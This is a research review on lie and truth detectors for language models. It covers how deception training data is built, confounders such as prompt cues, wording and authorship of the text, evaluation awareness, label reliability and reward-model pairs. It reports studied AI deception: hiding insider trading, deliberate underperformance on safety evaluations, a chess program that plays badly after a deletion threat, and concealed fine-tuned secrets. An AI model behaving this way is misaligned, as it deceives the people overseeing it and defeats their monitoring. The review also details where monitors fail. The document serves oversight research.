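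They then trained a very small transformer on sequences of two subjects with one attribute each. The attributes were either both correct or both random. The model first memorised which attribute went with which subject. It then developed a linear separation between true and false sequences by comparing the attribute it predicted with the one in the sequence.

"True" in this toy world means only that the attribute is the one most often seen with the subject. The mechanism detects a departure from the usual pairing, which is what a swap produces. It might therefore miss a falsehood that the training data repeats more often than the truth. The experiment shows that a truth direction can arise this way, but large models may develop one in other ways.

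Old scientific errors are a good test because people once stated them often. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026) trained probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements, then applied the probes to claims that historical figures believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether carries light. They scaled each probe's scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

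After training Llama 3.3 70B to play these figures, they found that the old errors scored 0.43 on average, while claims both true and accepted at the time scored 0.86. The role-play training added only 0.05 of the 0.43, so the errors evidently scored well above ordinary falsehoods before it. The probe may partly measure familiarity, or old scientific errors may be less blatant than "Baghdad is in China".

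The small shift is evidence that the probe does not mainly follow what the model is currently asserting. But the role-play still had some effect, since it lowered scores less for errors the character would have accepted than for errors on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track coherence or likelihood.

Surrounding text affects the probes too. *Truth-value judgment in language models* placed supporting and contradicting sentences before a claim and found that probe scores often changed even when the context should have had no bearing on the claim's truth. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), context that contradicted a model's stored knowledge altered the truth direction more than context that agreed with it. Even adding "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed the direction enough that Poulis and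 colleagues' probes, trained on bare statements, no longer transferred well. A monitor is applied to statements inside long conversations, so a probe trained on isolated sentences about cities would constantly face such changes.

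## Do deception detectors recognise lies that nobody constructed?

Unlike a truth probe, which judges a statement regardless of who made it, a deception detector also has to judge the speaker, because a falsehood is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Researchers who train such a detector therefore need lies as well as falsehoods, and they mostly have to produce the lies themselves. Lies for testing are just as hard to find. None of the main studies had a supply of lies from ordinary use, and the closest they come is a lie the model told in its own words in a situation built to provoke it.

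### How the training lies are made

The best-known training data uses instruction pairs, in which the same statement appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) prefills a reply such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" and trains the probe on the model's activations on that reply. It leaves out the last five tokens, so the activations all come from before the point where the statement turns out to be true or false.

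Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained one probe on such pairs and another on the model's replies in short role-plays, where a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. In the role-plays, the scenario changes with the label.

A third approach is to ask the model about its own answer. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) instruct a model to answer questions about cities honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They then ask it "did you lie in the last message?" and train the probe on the activations at the "Yes" or "No". They discard cases where the model answers honestly but then says it lied, so in the training data "Yes" occurs only after a lie, while "No" can follow a lie or an honest answer.

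*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduces DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 pairs of replies. Each pair answers a single prompt, with one truthful reply and one deceptive reply. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. One reply admits the incident and the other denies it. The prompt used to generate the data shows that a language model was instructed to write each scenario and both replies in a single pass, so neither reply is an edit of the other.

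The prompt also requires the truthful reply to reveal something the assistant would have an incentive to hide. Truthful replies in DolusChat therefore often contain bad news, and a detector could learn to recognise that tone instead of honesty. Cundy and Gleave tested this on one example, in which a museum guide falsely says that auditors have verified a company's environmental record. Their detector gave the lie a probability above 0.9999 of being deceptive. The probability stayed above 0.999 when they rewrote the lie in casual English, in Russian and in verse, and fell almost to zero when they changed a few words to make the reply true. But a lie padded with words common in the truthful replies, such as "unfortunately", scored only 0.07. In this example, the detector responded to both truth and wording.

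Only one of the main training sets relies on editing. To make it, von Klinski and colleagues adapted Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and translations. They had a user ask for a fact and prefilled the reply with a true or swapped statement.

| Training data | Where the lie comes from | Made by editing? | What else could reveal the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed instructions | The same prefilled statement under an instruction to be honest or deceptive | No | The instruction |
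| Role-play | The model's reply in a scenario that favours truth or deceit | No | The scenario |
| Follow-up question | The model lies on instruction, then confesses or denies it | No | The instruction, and the word "Yes" |
| DolusChat | Another model writes both replies to order | No | The tone and wording |
| Swapped facts | Someone changes one item in a true statement | Yes | The mismatch the swap creates |

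### Near-perfect scores in scripted scenarios

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios where it hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. The model wrote these replies itself and nobody edited them, so the training transferred to lies of a different kind. The researchers still considered the performance too weak for a robust defence.

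The detection rates have since fallen. When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the method, they could reproduce the published rate only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled from all the ordinary chats, although the probe classifies a reply by its average score. Setting the threshold on average scores lowered the detection rate on role-plays from 96% to 73.2%. The correction shouldn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

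False alarms are a separate problem. Natarajan and colleagues report that probes trained on opposed instructions sometimes flag honest replies, and that their own baseline probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one test case, about Boeing, the model's role gave it a reason to lie, but it told the truth and the baseline probe flagged the reply as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

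### Putting truth and falsehood in the same mouth

Von Klinski and colleagues tested this possibility on a larger scale. They gave three models 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation, with about 100 yes-or-no questions for each. They kept a question only if every model answered it correctly as a helpful assistant and wrongly in character, which left 8,916 responses. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant, even if it fits the character, because a user who reads the falsehood is misled either way.

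When each answer appears under its own prompt, the prompt reveals the label, and the model also assigns the honest answer a higher probability in 83% of pairs. The *shared-persona prefill* places both answers under the persona's prompt, so the prompt no longer reveals the label, but the dishonest answer is now usually the more probable one.

Three further tests each set truth against one other property.

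- For likelihood, the model reads a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and nearly all the earlier answers are wrong. The false answer to the next question is then more probable than the true one in every pair. (The quiz also states the correct answer each time, so a probe could do well by checking the reply against it.)
- For persona belief, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
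- For compliance, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one as "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that the probe always ranks the true answer as more honest.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
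| Opposed instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Swapped facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Swapped facts and forced opposites | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-based probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 once the prompt no longer revealed the label. The probes trained on DolusChat and on swapped facts barely changed. In both training sets, the true and false replies follow the same kind of prompt, so the probes could not learn the prompt as a cue.

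The swapped-fact result matters most for the question of editing, because a probe trained on edited negatives ranked unedited falsehoods almost as well as probes trained on DolusChat or on instructed lies. It came less close to the other probes on the other two models. With separate prompts, it scored 0.735 on Gemma 3 and 0.672 on Gemma 4. With the shared persona, it scored 0.668 on Gemma 3 and 0.215 on Gemma 4.

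Because the shared persona leaves only the truthful answer out of place, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers under the helpful assistant's prompt. The instruction-based probe recovered to 0.819 and the follow-up probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991, so prefilled text does not simply confuse the probes. But in this version the false answer is the one that doesn't belong. A probe that treated out-of-place text as deceptive would also fail with the shared persona and succeed here. (Whether models can recognise prefilled text is a question in its own right.)

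### What the compliance test measures

DolusChat's AUROC of 0.032 on compliance means that the probe nearly always scored the wrong answer in the right brackets as more honest than the right answer in the wrong brackets. The probe may still respond to truth. Suppose that being true adds t to an answer's honesty score and following the instruction adds c. The test compares an answer that gets only t with one that gets only c, so an AUROC near zero shows that c is larger than t. Comparing "(13)" with "(11)", which both use the wrong brackets, would measure t alone.

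Probes trained on the same data can also differ greatly from one model to another. DolusChat's compliance score was 0.032 on Llama but 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4. The swapped-fact probe scored 0.000 on persona belief with Gemma 3 and 1.000 with Gemma 4. When several properties predict the training labels, the one a probe relies on seems to depend heavily on how the model represents them.

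The method of fitting the probe may matter too. The older probe from Zou and colleagues uses almost the same opposed instructions as the Goldowsky-Dill probe but is fitted differently. With the shared persona, it did much better than the Goldowsky-Dill probe on Llama (0.824 against 0.438) and much worse on Gemma 3 (0.201 against 0.613). Attributing a failure to the training data is therefore risky when the evidence comes from only one model.

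On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 with the shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders remain to be found. One possibility is that the model answers the follow-up question as the character. A conspiracy theorist who has just said that the Moon landing was real might well agree that this was a lie.

### Training data that sets truth against obedience

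Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, in the last row of the table, adds *forced opposites* to the swapped facts. For example, the prompt says "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The dataset includes both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" deceptive. The model assigns more than 99% probability to the obedient, false reply, so a probe that relied on likelihood or obedience would get these examples wrong.

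The training set has equal parts affirmative statements, negated statements and forced opposites. The negated statements and some of the forced opposites make it harder for the probe to rely on the mismatch that a swap creates. For example, "No" is the honest reply when asked whether oxygen has the symbol Ne.

The researchers then checked which changes accounted for the improvement on Llama. The original truth probe reads the activations at the last word of a bare statement and scored 0.607 with the shared persona. Reading them at the marker that ends the turn raised the score to 0.898 without changing the training statements. Adding a chat format made little difference, and adding the forced opposites raised the score to 0.976. Much of the apparent fault in the training statements therefore came from where the probe read the activations. On compliance, the forced opposites accounted for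 nearly all of the improvement, raising the score from 0.105 to 1.000.

The perfect scores on the three tests are weak evidence by themselves, since the researchers built the training data to break the correlations that those tests exploit, as they acknowledge. The persona results are better evidence because the training data contains no personas. The probe scored at least 0.900 on average with all three models. It did worst on fictional characters, scoring only 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. On that model, the DolusChat probe also did better with the shared persona, 0.934 to 0.900. All the conversations have a single turn and a system prompt that assigns the persona, whereas a deployed model may drift into a persona over a long conversation.

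### Lies in the model's own words

If detectors fail because someone else wrote the lies they learned from, then training on a model's own lies should help. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) set out to test this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one, a chess program reads that its developers will delete it if it plays too well, then picks a losing move. In another, a model changes a correct answer to agree with the user.

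They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, using half of the types of lie for training and the rest for testing. On new examples of the training types, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. A detector trained on cases where a model denied having one particular ability could recognise when a model pretended to be bad at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. The apparent similarity of the settings predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie did.

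Nobody had edited these lies or written them to order, so constructed text cannot be the whole problem. The study doesn't show whether a model's own lies are better training data than constructed lies, because it has no matching detector trained only on constructed lies. Its detectors are also fine-tuned models that answer a question, and probes might behave differently.

Only the wording of the lies was natural. In several examples that Hopkins and colleagues print, the honest and deceptive answers follow different prompts. For instance, only the deceptive chess program receives a threat. A detector that reads the whole conversation could learn to recognise the threat rather than the lie, much as a probe can learn to recognise an instruction to deceive.

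Another explanation is that the part of the model that writes the reasons for an answer may have no access to the real reason. If so, no amount of training on "Did you lie?" would help. In one setting, earlier examples teach the model to pick whichever answer has a star beside it. When asked for its reasons, it gives a plausible argument and never mentions the star. Models did better when asked whether another AI had lied. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting and no fine-tuning.

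### Does more varied training help?

Hopkins and colleagues found that combining more types of lie did not improve transfer to new types. Other results are more encouraging, but they concern variety in something other than the type of lie.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters while varying the style of the text. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores collapsed when the style changed. Probes trained on several styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. A change of style works like a label-preserving edit, since a reworded lie is still a lie. The paper attributes the probes' fragility to narrow training data rather than to a limit on what probes can detect. Detecting the same sort of lie in a new style is easier than detecting a new sort of lie, so this result doesn't contradict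 Hopkins and colleagues.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, factual statements, layer and tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the statements. They infer that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement.

That inference is stronger than the numbers support. In this design, only the instruction differs between the two classes, so changing it is bound to change what the probe learns, whether the probe picks up an intention or the instruction's wording. The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they wrote 57 instruction pairs but tried only three layers.

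The practical benefit was modest. Across ten datasets, the average AUROC was 0.689 with the standard instruction pair and 0.797 with the best pair for each dataset, but the best pairs were chosen after the results were known. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a later account of the same work, reports a gain of only 0.032 for a single probe used everywhere. Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied instruction pairs on 31 models and found a median accuracy of 0.81, slightly lower than the 0.84 with the original pair.

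Another approach keeps the training data unchanged and limits which directions the probe can use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that the directions a probe weights most heavily seem to encode surface features of its training source. The researchers had a language model inspect each direction and choose those that seemed to represent deception in general. Restricting the probe to those directions closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable score on reports of insider trading, but only 25% on deliberate underperformance.

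### Models trained to lie

Fine-tuning can also make a model lie. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One group of these models assumes the user is female and uses feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. In their written reasoning, the models state what they are concealing, which is some evidence that they believe it.

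Detectors that had worked on prompted lies did much worse on lies that nobody constructed. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the instruction-based probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the follow-up probe. Both probes could still partly separate lies from honest responses, with an AUROC of 0.75, so part of the failure came from the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary chat.

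The two probes also seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, the follow-up probe scored 0.85, so the fine-tuning had probably weakened that probe. The instruction-based probe was near chance even on the prompted model.

### How certain are the labels?

All of these scores depend on knowing which replies are lies. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled replies using simple rules, such as whether a model changed its answer after a hint. But models sometimes change their answers at random, and the rules counted those changes as lies. GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case and changed about 25% of them. GPT-5's labels are not fully reliable either. In samples of ten or fewer, it agreed with a human annotator on between 60% and 100% of cases, depending on the type of lie.

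Liars' Bench, a widely used benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, has a similar problem in at least one setting. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), when a model is told to deceive, its reply counts as a lie if it gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. In other settings, a model denies knowing the answer when the user states a harmful purpose, or chooses a different multiple-choice answer than it does under neutral conditions. Cooney and colleagues report that earlier detectors scored near chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

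They also had a language model check the multiple-choice answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The checking model disputed the answer key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Even if every disputed "lie" were honest, a perfect detector would flag the other 66% and could reach a balanced accuracy of 83%. Wrong labels could therefore explain a mediocre score in this setting, but not one near chance.

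Smith and colleagues argue that more careful labelling would not fully solve the difficulty. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. They compare this to a stick insect, which misleads predators without planning to. If detectors respond differently to reflexes and to plans, their results on one are weak evidence of how they would perform on the other.

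A second doubt is that a model playing a role, such as the secret agent guarding classified documents, may be writing fiction. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' insider-trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha with an elaborate background. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see various prompts in real use. Most of the models judged most of the prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict themselves, much less plausible than genuine ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The factual lies and role-plays in Hopkins and colleagues' study also come from MASK. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking about plausibility may itself make a model suspicious, so the models may not have had these doubts when answering the prompts.

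Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning and was hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, so "I am Qwen" was not a lie. They based this experiment on a Liars' Bench setting in which models misdescribe themselves, and where Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe scored 0.984. If some of those statements are sincere, the probe must be detecting something other than lying, such as the prompt.

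Mistakes of this kind do more damage than random ones. If researchers label sincere answers to a whole class of prompts as lies, the prompt predicts the label, and a detector can score well by learning how the researchers assigned labels.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a contradiction of the model's default belief, which avoids the question of intent. They ask the assistant each question five times to check that its answer is stable, which makes the labels dependable. But passing their test shows that a detector can recognise statements the assistant would reject, and dialogue in novels contains many such statements even though the novelist isn't lying.

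A model's written reasoning can show that it is deceiving when it states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues think labels based on such statements are sound for current models, but under this method every deception that the reasoning doesn't state is labelled honest. The labels can also favour detectors that read the reasoning. In Cooney and colleagues' tests on the fine-tuned models, the best detector was a language model that read the reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected those lies because the reasoning revealed them.

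## Can the monitored model itself tell that text was edited?

Any reader can see an inserted "not" or a rare name, but another kind of trace would exist only in the activations of the model that supposedly wrote the text. If those activations represent that the words are not the model's own, a probe could learn to detect that instead of dishonesty. It would still score well on any dataset where the dishonest replies are less like the model's own writing than the honest ones.

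Some common training sets fit that description. In the opposed-instruction pairs, the repeated statement is a true scientific fact, according to von Klinski and colleagues. A model told to lie would not normally state that fact, so it was less likely to write the copy labelled deceptive. With swapped facts, the model would not have written the false reply. DolusChat is less exposed to this problem because another model wrote both replies.

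Deception probes must detect more than whether the model wrote the text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes caught lies that the model had written itself, which a probe that only detected other authors' text would have missed. But a probe could still rely partly on authorship, in which case it would do better on constructed lies than on the model's own and would wrongly flag honest text by other authors.

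### What models say when asked

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues tested whether models notice text they did not write. They started with 1,527 everyday choices, such as tea or coffee, and kept only those where a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test. The researchers then inserted text in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or as a complete earlier reply, and asked the model whether someone else had written any of its side of the conversation.

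Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of the insertions that contradicted its preference, depending on where they were, and never disowned a genuine reply. With the most helpful prompting, it recognised 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Warning models in advance also helped them detect insertions, but it made them disown more of their genuine text.

Whether models recognized inserted text depended mostly on its style. Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often when a different model had reworded it, and less often when it imitated their own replies. Whether a model abandoned the inserted position depended mainly on whether that position contradicted its preference. In 32% to 40% of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 either flagged the text but followed it anyway, or departed from it without flagging it, so a model can react to inserted text without reporting it.

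The results were less consistent on longer transcripts. When asked who had written them, Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding transcripts and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. Some models were more inclined to claim successful work as their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro said "I remember the whole thinking process" about a bug that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed. The evaluation software had added hidden tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. A probe could use the same tags, and researchers might not notice because the software's transcript viewer doesn't display them.

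For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations and replaced one assistant turn. They asked each model how likely it was that the turn came from a different source than the other assistant messages. The AUROC ranged from 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.34 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

The models in that test were probably noticing a mismatch between the replacement turn and the rest of the conversation. The test doesn't measure whether a model recognises its own writing, since the conversations came from public datasets and the tested model hadn't written the surrounding turns. Six of the 14 models had supplied replacement turns, but for any given model, it made little difference who had written the replacement.

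Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about written reasoning in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* They altered the reasoning of four open models, for example by inserting an irrelevant step, deleting the second half or substituting another model's reasoning. Even after a warning, the models were usually only a little better than chance at saying whether something had changed. The models apparently notice odd reasoning, whoever wrote it. They detected changes to other models' reasoning about as well as changes to their own. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they located it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but they located a paraphrased or missing step in only a few percent of cases.

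### What models say without being asked

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model that tampering was possible. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, warns that yes-or-no questions about tampering are unreliable because models tend to answer yes, a bias that Hahami and colleagues reported earlier. Wang and colleagues partly guard against this by asking for "me" or "not me" and by counting false alarms. In their tests, though, accuracy on the longer transcripts fell to near chance for almost every model when the question didn't mention insertion.

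Wang and colleagues also had the 14 models simply continue the conversations. Each model mentioned tampering in less than 1% of its continuations, out of 38,808 in total. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers had replaced an assistant turn with a passage about the software tool LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the probability of tampering at 100% when asked, but when told to continue the conversation, it ignored the passage and went on with the original subject.

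Cetoli's benchmark avoids the question. While a model answers a factual question, a program replaces every "the" in the answer with another word, such as "canoe", and the model continues from the altered text. Cetoli ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 open models, and three other language models judged the replies.

The replies rarely identified the edit. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked on the odd word, but fewer than 0.1% overall stated that a word had been substituted. Many models gave made-up explanations instead. Gemma 3 27B's explanation was that it had been trying to be playful, and Qwen2.5-14B's was a typo in the user's question. In 62% to 97% of replies, the answer became incoherent or fixated on the odd word.

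Cetoli also measured *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a token. For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each swap was higher than in an unaltered answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The model with the largest rise remarked on the odd word in only 13% of replies, while the model that remarked on it most often had a rise of 0.18 nats. So the swap affected the models' predictions whether or not they mentioned it.

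This doesn't show that the models represented the word as someone else's, because "canoe" in place of "the" would disrupt predictions in any text. Making the same substitution in the user's message would show whether a model reacts differently when the altered words are supposedly its own.

### What the activations carry

Better evidence that models process their own text differently comes from G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They measured entropy,

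H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ,

where pᵥ is the probability the model gives to token v as the next one. Entropy is low when the model is confident about what comes next. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and the researchers then ran each model over all the answers. Every model had lower average entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. One model's unusually predictable writing can't explain this, because each model was most confident on a different set of answers.

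The difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. It was also absent in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained as an assistant. Tests on small or base models could therefore miss a signal present in the models people want to monitor.

G. and Lindsey then looked for the difference in the activations. They kept the model and the chat format fixed and replaced the model's side of some conversations with text from Qwen-2.5-3B. They grouped the activations by how surprising the latest token was, or by how uncertain the model was about the next one, and averaged each group. For the model's own text, these averages varied along directions nearly perpendicular to those for the replaced text. A linear probe could plausibly use this difference to tell the two kinds of text apart.

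The experiment doesn't isolate a "not my text" feature, though, because Qwen-2.5-3B is a small model and its replies may differ in quality as well as authorship. G. and Lindsey don't know how models distinguish their own text, but suggest that models may partly recognise their own style. Surprise also contributes to the distinction. When the researchers shifted activations in the direction associated with surprising input, the model became less certain of the next token.

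Foreign text is hard to separate from improbable text because a model usually finds other authors' words less likely than its own. Von Klinski and colleagues' likelihood test, where the false answer is the probable one, comes closest to measuring this for deception probes. On Llama, the instruction-based probe tended to rate the improbable truth as less honest than the probable falsehood. The probe may partly detect foreign text, but it may instead detect disobedience, because the test rewards wrong answers. The swapped-fact probe always rated the truth as more honest, so improbability evidently didn't determine its ranking.

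A model's answer about whether it wrote a text may also depend on different activations than its confidence does. G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to choose a food and prefilled an answer about haggis, and the model correctly reported the prefill. They then replaced the stored activations for the user's question with those from a question about haggis. The model stopped reporting a prefill, even when they swapped the activations only after the answer was complete. The model seems to compare what the user asked for, or what it had planned to say, with what the answer contains.

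When G. and Lindsey restricted the change to the directions they had linked to surprise and entropy, the model's answer about whether it wrote the text stayed the same. The remaining directions produced the whole effect. So even when a model outputs "I wrote this", its activations may still distinguish the text from the model's own.

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) identifies a direction in the model's activations that controls whether it claims to have written a text. The direction was derived from pairs of texts written by the model and by others. Adding it at the most effective layers made the model claim authorship every time, regardless of who had written the text, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship. These results don't show that deception probes use this direction. Comparing it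 with a deception probe's direction in the same model would be a first check that needs little compute.

### Conversations that look like tests

A model may also represent that a whole conversation is artificial, even when none of the text has been edited. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish tests from real use. Their preferred probe was the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" after questions such as whether the model was being evaluated. On a separate set of test and deployment prompts, it had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for special-character count.

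They then applied it to four datasets used to study deception. It classified as tests 100% of the insider-trading prompts, 94% of those on deliberate underperformance, 81% of the role-plays and 37% of a set called AI Liar. These results may partly reflect format, because the prompts classified as tests often had more structured text, and it misclassified real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark items.

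If every prompt in a dataset looks like a test, that resemblance alone can't separate the honest replies from the deceptive ones. But it could help a probe separate deceptive replies in a test from ordinary chat, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to set their threshold. Artificiality may also sometimes vary with the label. In the insider-trading and underperformance sets, Nguyen and colleagues used conversations scripted by another model, and the deceptive ones tended to look more like tests than the honest ones. They caution that this needs more investigation.

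The model may also represent this information without using it. When Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, shifting its activations along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

### The missing experiment

No study appears to have shown a deception probe relying on a "not my text" signal. In the nearest result, from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on DolusChat and tested it on truthful and deceptive replies they had elicited from the monitored model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful replies at thresholds that caught nearly all the lies.

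The source of the text affected the scores, but not in the way the authorship explanation predicts. The model wrote the falsely flagged replies itself, but it wrote neither class in the training data, so authorship couldn't have predicted the training label. The researchers attribute the false alarms to a general mismatch between the two sets of replies, since DolusChat's are shorter and more uniform. With the 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on the model's own replies also raised many false alarms on DolusChat.

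In *Telling FIBS*, where the dataset contained replies that models had generated themselves, Hollinsworth and colleagues added replies that those models had not generated, so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that a probe would otherwise have used the shortcut. Removing text that a model didn't write also wouldn't be enough to make detectors general, as Hopkins and colleagues found with models' own lies.

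A direct test needs unedited honest text that the monitored model didn't write. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on model A, using A's honest replies and versions of them edited to be false. Model B, of similar size and ability, then answers the same questions, and the researcher keeps only the answers that A also believes and places them in A's turn. The probe should score these answers like A's honest replies if it learned to detect falsehood, and like the edited versions if it learned to detect text that A didn't write.

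| Text placed in A's turn | If the probe detects falsehood | If the probe detects "not my text" |
|---|---|---|
| A's own honest reply | Low | Low |
| B's honest reply, unaltered | Low | High |
| A's own lie | High | Low |
| A's reply, edited to be false | High | High |

The second row is the most informative, because its text is foreign to A but neither false nor edited. If the probe flagged 5% of A's honest replies and 40% of B's, it would be responding to something other than falsehood. The cause could be B's style rather than the text being foreign to A, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with the roles reversed, training a probe on B and testing it on both sets of honest replies. A probe that detects foreign text should now flag A's replies more often, whereas one that responds to B's style should still flag B's more often.

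One further control would be to compare replies that are equally probable per token under A, which would show whether surprise accounts for the difference. Another would be to make label-preserving edits to A's own replies, which would show how much a small edit adds when most of the text is still A's.

The researcher could also use honest replies alone to find the direction a that best separates A's text from B's, scale it to length 1, and remove it from each activation x:

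x′ = x − (aᵀx)a.

If the probe then did worse on edited falsehoods but as well as before on A's own lies, that would be good evidence that it had relied on authorship. If it did worse on both, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might represent lying and text it didn't write along overlapping directions.

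## Do reward models learn the edit instead of the preference?

A probe or hallucination detector learns from labels on single texts. A reward model also scores one response at a time, but it learns from pairs, and its training depends only on the difference between the two scores. If one response is an edited copy of the other, most of their shared content has little effect on that difference, which comes mostly from the edit. Builders like such pairs for this reason, but it also means the reward model may learn the edit instead of the preference.

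### What cancels within a pair

Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x, the probability that people prefer response y_w to response y_l is

P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where r is the reward model's score. Training minimises −log σ(d), where d is the preferred response's score minus the other's. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a lead of 3 points for the preferred response reduces it to 0.05.

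Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = wᵀh(x, y) + b. Then

d = wᵀ(h_w − h_l),

where h_w and h_l are the features of the two responses. The constant b cancels, and so does every feature with the same value in both responses. If both are polite, on topic and in French, the pair provides no information about whether people value politeness, relevance or French.

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient of the loss on a pair of responses is (σ(d) − 1)(h_w − h_l), so the weights move only along the difference between the two responses.

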